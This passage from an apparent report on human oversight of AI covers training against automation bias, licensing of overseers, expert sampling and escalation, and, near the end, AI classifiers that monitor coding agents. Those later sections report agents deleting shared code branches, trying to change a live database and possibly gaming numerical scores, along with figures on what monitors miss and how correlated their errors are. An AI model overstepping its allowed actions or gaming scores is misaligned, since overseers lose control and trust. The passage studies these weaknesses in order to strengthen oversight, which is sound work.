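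But the benefit was narrow. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory produced the reverse pattern. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. A course on the CT tool should therefore include missed bleeds, false alarms and misleading probabilities, because practice with one may not help with the others.

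Manzey also co-wrote a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, but they also suggest that the right training can make some of the resulting errors much rarer.

### General courses on AI

A general course covers what AI can and can't do, and advises people to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received correct recommendations for all six cases. The other half received recommendations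 containing deliberate errors for three of them.

The physicians with correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

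Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Automation bias also can't explain the whole gap between the groups, because physicians who ignored the wrong advice still lacked the correct advice that the other group received.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial of an addition to such training. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, together with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval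 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings and traffic lights may have helped simply by showing physicians which cases to doubt, so the result doesn't show that the physicians became better at spotting errors themselves.

Training people to use AI can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. Harvard's D3 Institute summarises an experiment in which consultants worked on a business case that was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The right answer was reached by 84.5% of those working without AI, 70.6% of those using GPT-4, and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and were also given an overview of prompt engineering (how to write instructions for a model). The overview may have made people more confident in the answers they got.

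Evaluations of general courses often do not measure error detection. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a randomised study of 274 people that tested an exercise in which participants play the part of a language model in training. Those who did the exercise rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, but these ratings reflect only what people think they know. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) tested knowledge directly, among trainees from the US Navy and local community colleges. They did better on the quizzes after each unit, but their scores on two broader AI literacy tests did not improve significantly. The first group had only 13 trainees, so the tests could have missed a modest gain.

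*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* measured doctors' performance and found that they scored higher after a course on using AI. But the study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the course from that of the AI.

Brief training can change behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends measuring what people do as well as what they report. For overseers, that means counting the errors they catch and the correct outputs they reject.

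### Teaching people where a system fails

Lessons on one system's weak points come closer to what an overseer needs. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people simple rules about when to rely on an AI system and when to ignore it. The lessons raised people's accuracy by 5.2% when they detected traffic lights in noisy images with the AI's help, but had no effect when they answered multiple-choice exam questions with a language model.

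Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. One likely cause is that the software described the model's weak points inaccurately. Another is that the earlier study measured success by people's accuracy. Someone may learn that the model is bad at a certain kind of question and still be unable to answer it alone, so their accuracy stays the same.

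Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use an AI model on each of 20 questions, taught them the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating the model's failures. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the questions were the same both times, there was no control group, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

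Some of the lessons also made people worse at anticipating failures. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit. A radiologist could make the same mistake by trusting the tool on every patient who hasn't had surgery.

Training can also make people too suspicious. According to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), earlier courses that taught people to recognise AI-generated pictures by their flaws often led them to reject more real pictures as well as more fakes. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from a lower threshold for calling any picture fake. The study's own brief, expert-led course improved analysts' accuracy on real pictures too, so better discrimination is possible. Reporting only the share of fakes caught would not distinguish better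 discrimination from a lower threshold.

### When the model changes

Knowledge of a system's weak points goes out of date when the system changes. Stringham and colleagues compared several language models on 4,900 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 got at least a third of the problems wrong on each of five skills, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Its successor GPT-4o had only one such weak skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. An overseer who had learned GPT-3.5's five weaknesses would have been needlessly suspicious of GPT-4o on most of them.

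The comparison also suggests that lessons about weak points become less useful as models improve, because fewer of the remaining errors fall into large, recognisable groups. This depends partly on the definition of a weak skill, since in medicine a group with a much lower error rate could still be worth teaching overseers about.

Retraining after every update would take a lot of time. In the radiologist's course, the two parts on the tool's failures and signals take four hours and the final test takes ten. Repeating them for four updates a year would take 56 hours, more than twice the length of the original course.

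The hospital could save most of this time by running each new version on its stored scans before anyone uses it. If the tool still misses the same kinds of bleed and its probabilities are as reliable as before, a short notice should be enough. If not, the radiologists need new lessons and a new test. The check requires someone who can compare the versions, and it misses any change that doesn't show up on the stored scans. It would also be harder to do for a general-purpose software agent, which does too many kinds of work for one fixed set of cases to cover.

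### When real errors are rare

People usually improve at a job by doing it, but overseers of a reliable system get little practice at catching errors. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day with an AI tool, 200 days a year, reads 10,000 scans. If the tool is wrong on 2 scans in 1,000, the radiologist has only 20 errors a year to catch and may never learn about the ones they miss. *Looks Fine to Me* found that visible failures could prompt people to check an agent's work more closely, but the effect did not always last.

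Seeded errors can provide the missing practice. If the hospital added one to every 100 scans, each radiologist would see 100 a year, five times as many as occur naturally, and would spend about five hours reading them. The software would immediately alert radiologists to any they missed, and would have to keep the old scans used for seeding out of current patients' records.

One seeded error per 100 scans is close enough to normal working conditions to show whether people stay alert. But at that rate it takes a year to collect as many errors as the final test contains, so one month would give too few to judge a radiologist by. The hospital could pool results across the department to notice a general decline sooner.

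Waiting for skills to decline before retraining people is risky because training takes time to work. Gan and Gan write that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve", and give an example in which reviewers need a skill level of 1 to cope when an automated checker fails, lose 10% of their skill each month, and get no benefit from new training until four months after the failure. Reviewers who start at 1 fall to 0.73 before the training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above, they have to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. The rate of loss is hypothetical, and none of the training trials described here seems to have retested people months later.

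### What training costs and who can take it

Published trials give some idea of how long training takes but little of what it would cost an employer. Stringham and colleagues' participants needed at most 75 minutes, including both tests, and the whole study cost $390. Bahner and colleagues paid each student €40 for two four-hour sessions. These sums leave out professional wages and most of the work of preparing the material.

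That preparation could be a large expense for a small employer. The radiologist's course takes 23 hours and uses 380 scans. If two other radiologists read each scan to confirm the diagnosis, they need a combined 38 hours. This adds about four hours per person for a department with ten trainees, but more than doubles the total hours for a hospital with one. Hospitals that use the same tool could share the scans, or the tool's provider could supply them, although it might prefer to leave out the tool's most embarrassing errors.

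People without deep knowledge of the subject can probably learn narrower oversight tasks, such as technical monitoring, which Ditz and colleagues distinguish from judging individual outputs. In Stringham and colleagues' study, people without graduate training in computing improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those who had it.

Bahner and colleagues' experiment suggests where the limit of training lies. The students had never used the simulator before, but after about a day most of those who had seen the aid fail could notice a fault that it missed, which required seeing that a reading had left its normal range. Few could tell that a diagnosis was wrong, because that required understanding what the readings meant together.

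A hospital technician could similarly learn to notice when the CT tool suddenly flags half as many scans as usual, to send every scan of a recent surgery patient for a closer look, and to switch the tool off when its results make no sense. This would relieve radiologists of some of the monitoring. But the technician could not tell whether the tool had missed a bleed on a particular scan, so the hospital would still need a radiologist with time to read the scans the technician sends.

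## Licences and certificates for overseers

A hospital that writes its own final test can lower the pass mark when it runs short of radiologists, and nobody outside would know. In some industries, employers can't decide alone who is qualified. Only licensed operators may work the controls of a US nuclear plant, and airline pilots must be qualified on the aircraft they fly. In Germany, the owner of a driverless vehicle must appoint a "technical supervisor" with qualifications specified by law. Nothing equivalent seems to exist for people who oversee AI systems in general, though professional bodies sell certificates and committees are drafting standards.

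### Reactor operators, pilots and technical supervisors

| | US reactor operators | Airline pilots | German technical supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Medical examination; usually a school diploma and three years' work in power plants | In the US, normally 1,500 flying hours | Engineering degree or technician's qualification; driving licence; clean record |
| Training | About 18 to 24 months | One to two months for each new aircraft type | The manufacturer's course, with no fixed length |
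| Examination | Written examination and operating test | Oral examination and simulator test | No state examination |
| Renewal | Every six years, with regular tests in between | Regular simulator checks, typically every 6 to 12 months | No expiry date |
| Covers | One plant | One aircraft type | Vehicles on which the supervisor has taken the course |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the operators at the controls and the senior operators who direct them. In the operating test, candidates respond to simulated faults while an examiner watches. According to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, the licence is valid only for the plant named in the application. It expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the job.

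Operators also take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To keep their licence active, they must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction before resuming the role. These rules make regular practice, which researchers recommend to counter deskilling, a legal requirement. Most shifts are uneventful, so operators have to practise handling faults in the simulator.

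The NRC prepares at least four initial examinations a year for commercial plants, while the plants prepare the rest and the NRC reviews them, according to its *Supporting Statement 10 CFR Part 55 Operators' Licenses* (2025). An AI regulator with few experts could do the same, though it would still need people who can recognise an examination that is too easy.

An airline pilot needs a general licence and, for jets and large aircraft, a type rating, which covers one model or a family of closely related ones. In Europe, the rating lapses after a year unless the pilot passes another check. Examiners simulate failures that a pilot may never meet in a career, such as an engine failing during take-off. Like the radiologist's final test, these checks don't show how alert the pilot is on an ordinary day.

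Germany's rules, which date from 2022, put more weight on education. The technical supervisor, who can deactivate a vehicle and approve its manoeuvres remotely, needs a qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering and must complete the manufacturer's course on the vehicle. Candidates with more than three penalty points on the driving register are ineligible.

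The supervisor may pass work to assistants who have no such degree but have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The assistants must take the manufacturer's training at least once a year, which must end with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. On the plainest reading of the rules, the supervisor needs neither the yearly training nor the test and can rely on a degree and a single course.

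In Germany, the authority checks a supervisor's papers when the vehicle's owner applies for permission to operate in an area, but it doesn't issue the supervisor a personal licence. The owner must report every change of staff, and the authority has to withdraw the permission if the owner no longer has a qualified supervisor. A shortage of supervisors would therefore visibly take vehicles off the road instead of quietly lowering the standard.

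The Bundestag amended the German rules in March 2026 but did not change these qualifications. The Bundesrat's text of the amendment, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), alters only the section on test permits.

### Whether these requirements limited supply

Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association, argues that the rule on supervisors of autonomous vehicles artificially excludes qualified people without measurably improving safety. It blames a similar rule for an "artificial skills shortage" among maintenance staff. That rule requires the people responsible for maintenance to have a master craftsman's certificate, or an engineering or technician's qualification with three years' experience. Audi has also lobbied for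 lower requirements for maintenance staff, according to Lobbyregister's *Unterstützung der Verordnung zum Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren ("AFGBV")* (2026).

Both would save money if the requirements fell, and Bitkom gives no figures for vacancies or rejected applicants. Its complaint about supervisors also gives too little weight to the assistants. Keeping 70 remote agents on duty around the clock, as Waymo does, takes about 350 employees. The German rule would be a serious obstacle if all of them had to be engineers, but five engineers would be enough if the one on duty directed 69 assistants. The rules don't limit the number of assistants, though an authority might well object to 69.

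German operators have had little chance to find out. Kellerhoff (2026), in *9 Jahre Testmodus*, reports that German public transport has been testing self-driving buses for nine years, and that two former flagship projects have closed. *Verkehrsministerium sieht erhebliche Hürden für autonomes Fahren* (2026) reports that the federal government's evaluation is also sobering. With so few vehicles in regular service, hardly anyone has needed a large team of supervisors. Bitkom also lists many obstacles, including approval procedures that vary by location.

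Aviation has a longer record with licences. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, the US Congress required airline first officers to hold the full airline licence, which normally takes 1,500 flying hours. Previously they could start with about 250. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the new rule would not have stopped either of them from flying.

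Soon after the rule took effect, the US Government Accountability Office's *Current and Future Availability of Airline Pilots* (2014) reported that 11 of 12 regional airlines had difficulty filling first officer posts. But it also found that pilots' median earnings had fallen by 9.5% after inflation between 2000 and 2012, when a shortage would normally raise them. The rule made the route into the job longer, but regional airlines also paid beginners poorly. Several raised starting pay steeply in 2022, when they badly needed pilots.

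The most obvious drawback of licensing nuclear operators for a single plant is that one plant can't quickly lend an operator to another that is short of staff.

### What the AI certificates test

Anyone can take the examination for the IAPP's AI Governance Professional certificate. The examination has 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, which laws and standards apply, and how an organisation should govern the development and use of AI systems. Holders renew the certificate every two years by paying a fee and completing further education, but they do not have to take another examination.

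ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit certificate, introduced in 2025, has a narrower purpose. Candidates must already hold a recognised qualification, such as ISACA's certificate for information systems auditors. The exam's 90 multiple-choice questions cover AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit techniques. Someone who passes should know which records to request about a hospital's CT tool and how to sample them.

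Neither examination requires candidates to find errors planted in a working system's output. A candidate could define automation bias, choose the right response to drift and still approve a scan on which the tool had missed a bleed.

Governance certificates are useful, though they suit compliance oversight much better than real-time oversight. They remain valid when the holder changes employer, unlike a reactor operator's licence, which is stronger evidence about its holder but only at one plant. Employers that offer the certificate as proof that their overseers can catch errors are misusing it, because the examination doesn't measure that ability.

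### The European draft standard

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

Older documents give the wrong number for the standard on human oversight. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, refers to prEN 18229-1 as a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Since May 2026, Part 1 has covered only logging (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). Human oversight is now in Part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published that draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

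The standard is late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026, but Part 1 went out for comment in late May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 May 2027. If Part 3 takes as long, it will appear in about August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties apply.

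DIN lists clauses in the draft on how quickly a person has to react, overload, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, testing for automation bias, and training material for designated overseers. But the only heading on competency concerns people who review matches from remote biometric identification systems.

This is probably because Part 3 of BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. "Testing for automation bias" therefore more likely means that the provider tests its product on users than that somebody examines each customer's staff. The hospital would still have to decide for itself whether its radiologist is good enough.

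Two other drafts also set no competence requirements for overseers. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which was open for international comment until February 2026, offers recommendations rather than requirements. SIST's *prEN 18274* (2025) sets competence requirements, but for professional AI ethicists.

### The case for a mandatory licence

A mandatory licence would mean that someone other than the employer had tested the overseer. It would also save time, because an inspector could check the licence in minutes and rely on the examiners' judgement of competence, which nobody would have to repeat at every inspection.

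Licensing improves the work in some occupations but not in others. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied US midwives between 1900 and 1940, when states and cities introduced licences at different times. It found that deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7% where midwives needed a licence. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2008) found that compulsory tests for US schoolteachers raised teachers' pay but not their quality, as measured by educational background.

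Many midwives of that period had no formal training, so even a basic requirement could make a difference, whereas teachers already had degrees. By the same logic, a licence would probably add less for radiologists, who have already passed years of medical examinations, than for overseers of hiring software or software agents, for whom no established profession sets a minimum standard.

Supporters also hope that a licence would give overseers grounds to refuse. An overseer told to approve everything could reply that doing so would put their licence at risk. This works better for a pilot, who keeps the licence after losing a job, than for a reactor operator, whose licence ends with the job. A separate rule, not the licence, gives an aircraft's captain the final say. Without a similar rule, a licensed overseer would be as easy to overrule as an unlicensed one.

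Data protection officers, the usual precedent for AI overseers, have legal protection without needing a licence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to have expert knowledge but sets no examination. It also forbids employers to dismiss or penalise them for doing their job. Lawmakers could protect AI overseers in the same way before a test exists.

The privacy field offers evidence that regulation can build a profession. In an article written while the AI Act was still a draft, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) recalls that demand for privacy professionals grew exponentially once regulators required organisations to designate qualified people. The IAPP, which sells professional credentials, recommends recognised credentials for AI governance and expects that hundreds of thousands of professionals will be needed in that field.

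But the same article estimates that the privacy profession was still short of tens of thousands of people, and describes organisations catching up on compliance long after the laws took effect. The IAPP concludes that professionalisation should have started earlier. One could equally conclude that a legal duty creates posts much faster than it produces people qualified to fill them.

Privacy staff could fill some oversight posts. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer points out that the GDPR already requires meaningful human involvement in automated decisions, so people who oversee data protection should have some of the skills needed. She also expects that training overseers and second-guessing the technology will be difficult when nobody can understand how it reaches its decisions.

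### The case against

Economists have good evidence that licensing reduces supply. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others don't, and estimated that licensing raises an occupation's wages by about 15% and cuts its employment by about 29%. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, used differences at state borders and estimated that licensing reduces labour supply by 17 to 27%.

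Suppose a licence cut the number of AI overseers by 29%, each remaining overseer checked as many outputs as before, and the unchecked outputs took effect anyway. To catch the same total number of errors, the remaining overseers would have to catch 1 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.4 times, as large a share of the errors they see. If half of the original overseers had a d′ of 2 and half a d′ of 1, as in the earlier example, they caught 64% and 26% of errors, or 45% on average. The licensed group would need to catch 63% to match the original total, so the examination would have to remove nearly all the weaker overseers.

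If the law forbids anyone to use an AI system without a licensed overseer, the shortage leads to fewer systems in use rather than more unchecked outputs. Whether that is good depends on the system. A hospital that switches off an unsupervised CT tool loses its help in finding bleeds, while switching off an automated fraud system like Michigan's might have spared thousands of people a false accusation.

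The 29% may not apply to overseers. Few of the occupations whose licensing differs between US states resemble AI oversight, and a licence's effect would depend on what it required. Requiring working radiologists to take a ten-hour test would deter far fewer people than requiring a new degree would.

Critics also worry that a licence would lock in immature knowledge. Germany chose its engineering requirement before it had any driverless fleets in regular service, and the requirement still stands four years later. Bitkom rightly says that a general degree is not enough to show that someone can work safely with a particular driving system. A syllabus on the weaknesses of current language models would age even faster, as the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o shows. A test of whether people catch errors could last longer, because examiners can replace old cases with new ones and keep the same pass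 mark. They would still need enough recent errors, with a known correct answer for each.

Making a credential compulsory also gives people a reason to buy a fake one. In January 2023, US prosecutors announced charges over a scheme in which three Florida nursing schools had allegedly sold more than 7,600 fake diplomas. The buyers still had to pass the national nursing examination, and about a third did. The examination stopped the rest, which is a good argument for independent testing. But those who passed had skipped the clinical training that the diploma was supposed to guarantee, which a written examination could not detect.

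### Narrower kinds of licence

A licence could cover a class of systems, such as all tools that look for bleeding or tumours on scans, with a short extra course for each product. The radiologist's course described earlier takes 23 hours, so separate licences for five tools would take 115 hours. One full licence plus four hours on the failures and signals of each further tool would take 39 hours. Most of the saving comes from not repeating the practice and the final test.

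Pilots qualified on the previous Boeing 737 could move to the 737 MAX after a short computer-based course, without a simulator session, because regulators allowed the two aircraft to share a type rating. The course didn't mention MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down on the basis of a faulty sensor. This happened in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had wanted to avoid simulator training because it would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. An AI provider would have the same reason to describe a new model as a minor update. Someone independent of the provider therefore has to decide which products belong in the same class, and test whether people trained on one can catch another's errors.

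Regulators could also license the company. Bitkom wants German law to accept an organisation as technical supervisor, with different employees doing different parts of the job. It cites a British concept in which a company operates vehicles that have no responsible user inside. The company could then train one group to advise vehicles and another to talk to passengers or the police. It would also be harder to blame a single employee for a failure that better staffing would have prevented. But the regulator would have to examine how the company chooses and tests its people, and individual overseers would have one less reason to refuse an order, because they would have no licence of their own to protect.

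Lawmakers could also make the certificate voluntary, as the UK plans to do at first for AI assurance professionals. People without it could still work, so supply would fall less than under a mandatory certificate, and employers could decide whether it was worth paying for. A voluntary certificate helps a hospital that wants a good radiologist but can't tell which candidate is best. It does nothing about an employer that prefers cheap overseers, because the people harmed by a missed error usually have no say in who is hired.

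Only a compulsory minimum would help that employer, and one modelled on the German rules for assistants need not exclude many people. Anyone with relevant experience could qualify without a degree by passing a practical test on the actual system every year. Most of the cost would then be in preparing the tests. Manufacturers of driverless vehicles already have to provide the training and the simulated faults, and the AI Act could place a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems.

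## Ways to manage with fewer experts

Training and licensing produce new overseers slowly, if at all. Employers who can't wait can have experts review only part of the work, such as the hard cases or a random sample, and leave the rest to juniors, programs or other AI systems. These arrangements all save time by letting some outputs through without an expert's attention, so their safety depends on how many errors those outputs contain.

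### Sending hard cases to a shared centre

Ten hospitals with the same CT tool could share a few specialists instead of each trying to hire its own. Staff at each hospital, or the tool itself, would send them the doubtful scans. Gaube and colleagues allow for this in their framework, where experts may review only borderline cases and overseers may work as a team in a control centre. Cases also wait less time when specialists share one queue than when they work separately.

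An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a program that sent each of a software agent's proposed actions to a small AI model. The model approved about 90% of them as routine and passed only the sensitive ones to a person, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic. The article doesn't give the number of harmful actions among those the model approved.

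The specialists can correct only the errors that reach them. Suppose the ten hospitals produce 1,000 outputs a day, of which 20 are wrong, and a specialist needs three minutes per case. Checking everything would take 50 hours. The table applies the signal detection formulas to the person who selects the cases:

| Selector's sensitivity | Cases passed on | Errors among them, out of 20 | Specialist time |
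|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 10% | 8 | 5 hours |
| d′ = 1 | 44% | 16 | 22 hours |
| d′ = 2 | 10% | 15 | 5 hours |
| d′ = 2 | 14% | 16 | 7 hours |

In the first row, 12 errors never reach the centre, however good its specialists are. The weaker selector can pass on 16 errors only by sending nearly half of all cases, which uses up much of the saving. Pooling therefore works best if juniors are good at noticing that something is odd, even if they can't tell what is wrong. People can learn to do this quickly for some faults, as the students who supervised a simulated life-support system did.

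The system could also send experts only the cases it is unsure about, but then no expert would see its confident errors. Adding a second AI system between the first and the experts may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI system that grade work against set criteria, and found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the other kind. Passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

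Escalation makes it easier for specialists to stay alert to errors, because about 8% of the cases they receive in the first row are wrong, compared with 2% overall. But juniors lose the cases they would learn most from, unless the centre tells them what it found.

### Checking a random sample

An expert can also check a random sample of a system's outputs. The number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error is:

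Sample size = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share of outputs that are wrong)

If 2% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer always recognises an error, the answer is 149. At three minutes each, that is about seven and a half hours of work, and the figure hardly changes whether the system produces ten thousand outputs or ten million. For a reviewer who misses some errors, the share in the formula has to be the share that are wrong and that the reviewer would recognise:

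| Outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer recognises | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 149 |
| 2% | 64% | 233 |
| 2% | 26% | 575 |
| 0.2% | 100% | 1,497 |

Sampling reduces the number of experts an employer needs, but those experts have to be good at recognising errors. To provide the same assurance, a reviewer who recognises a quarter of the errors has to check almost four times as many outputs as one who recognises them all.

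Checking a sample also does little for the people harmed by the errors. If the CT tool reads 10,000 scans a month and gets 200 wrong, a sample of 149 will contain about three of those errors on average. The other 197 take effect, and the three do too if the expert reviews the sample at the end of the month. Finding one error also doesn't show how common errors are. To estimate a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, the expert would have to check around 750 scans.

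Knowledge of the system can greatly reduce the number of cases experts need to sample. In an earlier example, half of the errors fell among the 5% of patients who had recently had surgery, so the tool was wrong on a fifth of their scans. A sample of 14 scans from that group would have a 95% chance of including an error. A random sample of 149 scans from all patients would include only seven or eight from that group.

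Sampling is most valuable for finding out early that a system is unfit for use. Michigan reviewed the fraud findings that its computer had made alone and reversed 85% of them. A competent reviewer who had checked two of those findings at random in the first week would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one error. But employees warned the agency about the computer's decisions, to no effect. Sampling is useful only if somebody has the power to suspend the system when the results are bad.

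### Work that a machine can verify

A computer can check some work completely, without an expert. The best example is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies that each step follows from the ones before.

In September 2026, Anthropic published such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one researcher and dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, so a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it. In a later experiment, 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them, although they started with 47 results from the first proof.

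Human checking of Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was much slower. Wiles presented the proof in 1993. According to Anthropic's account of the project, several mathematicians had been examining it for two months when a question from one of them exposed a serious gap. Wiles took another year to repair it.

Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but people still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the theorem in its proof matched the version in Lean's standard library. This was possible because mathematicians had already written that version. For a new theorem, an expert has to judge whether the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, though reading the statement is far less work than reading the proof.

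Most work has no such automatic checker, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as a correct result or because the computer lacks the facts it needs. For example, a program checking whether a patient has a brain bleed can't examine the brain directly. If it could answer more reliably from the scan, it would be a better CT tool, but it would still make errors. Whether a job applicant deserves an interview depends partly on what the employer values.

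Software falls in between, because tests can show that a program gives the right answer in the cases somebody thought to include, but usually not that it does what the customer wanted. At Nuro, agents work overnight on tasks where a numerical score shows whether each change is an improvement. One ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. With a score like that, the engineer doesn't have to watch the agent all night. But an agent can raise the score with a change that is bad in some way the score doesn't measure, so somebody should still read the pull requests.

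A program can also enforce a prohibition even if it can't judge the work as a whole. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. These blocks work without an expert on hand, but they cover only dangers that somebody foresaw.

Even the Fermat project needed another kind of oversight, because Lean checks the proof but not what the agents do on their computers while writing it. In the rerun, each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. An AI classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

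### AI that monitors AI

Claude Code's "auto mode" is a version of this arrangement for ordinary users. The software passes each action to an AI classifier instead of asking the user to approve it. The classifier blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic built it after incidents in which agents took more initiative than their users intended. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, and another tried to change a live database.

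The saving in attention is considerable. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

Auto mode also blocked more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment than the human testers did, 89% compared with 13.6%, and it did no worse as sessions grew longer. Anthropic then examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users choose their mode and may use manual approval for riskier work.

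The classifier's performance depends heavily on the cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation from April 2026, tested an earlier version on tasks where it was clear what the user wanted but not how far the agent was allowed to go. Auto mode as a whole missed 81% of the risky actions and wrongly stopped 19.8% of the safe ones, compared with 17% and 0.4% in Anthropic's own figures for real traffic. This was partly because some file edits never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the risky actions it did check. The test was deliberately hard, so its figures don't describe everyday use. But an employer would most want a second opinion when instructions are ambiguous, and someone who knows what the user meant is better placed to give it than the classifier.

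An AI monitor also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it monitors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two checkers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

Share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

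Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5% of false claims, so using both would cut the better checker's misses by 90%. With a correlation of 0.3, which is typical of the models in the study, both accept about 2.5%, so using both cuts those misses by only about half.

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models, drawn from 15 openly available ones, judge the same statements. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. The test paired each false statement with a true one, which left far more chances for error than most real work does. Choosing models from different families barely helped. With one way of reading the models' internal states, it lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8%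 to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

Adding more monitors has the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar mistakes among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

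People and AI monitors can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers rejected about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937), but only about 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). The commands that auto mode missed seem to have looked more innocent to people as well. If auto mode and the testers had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. A skilled and attentive reviewer might have stopped many more.

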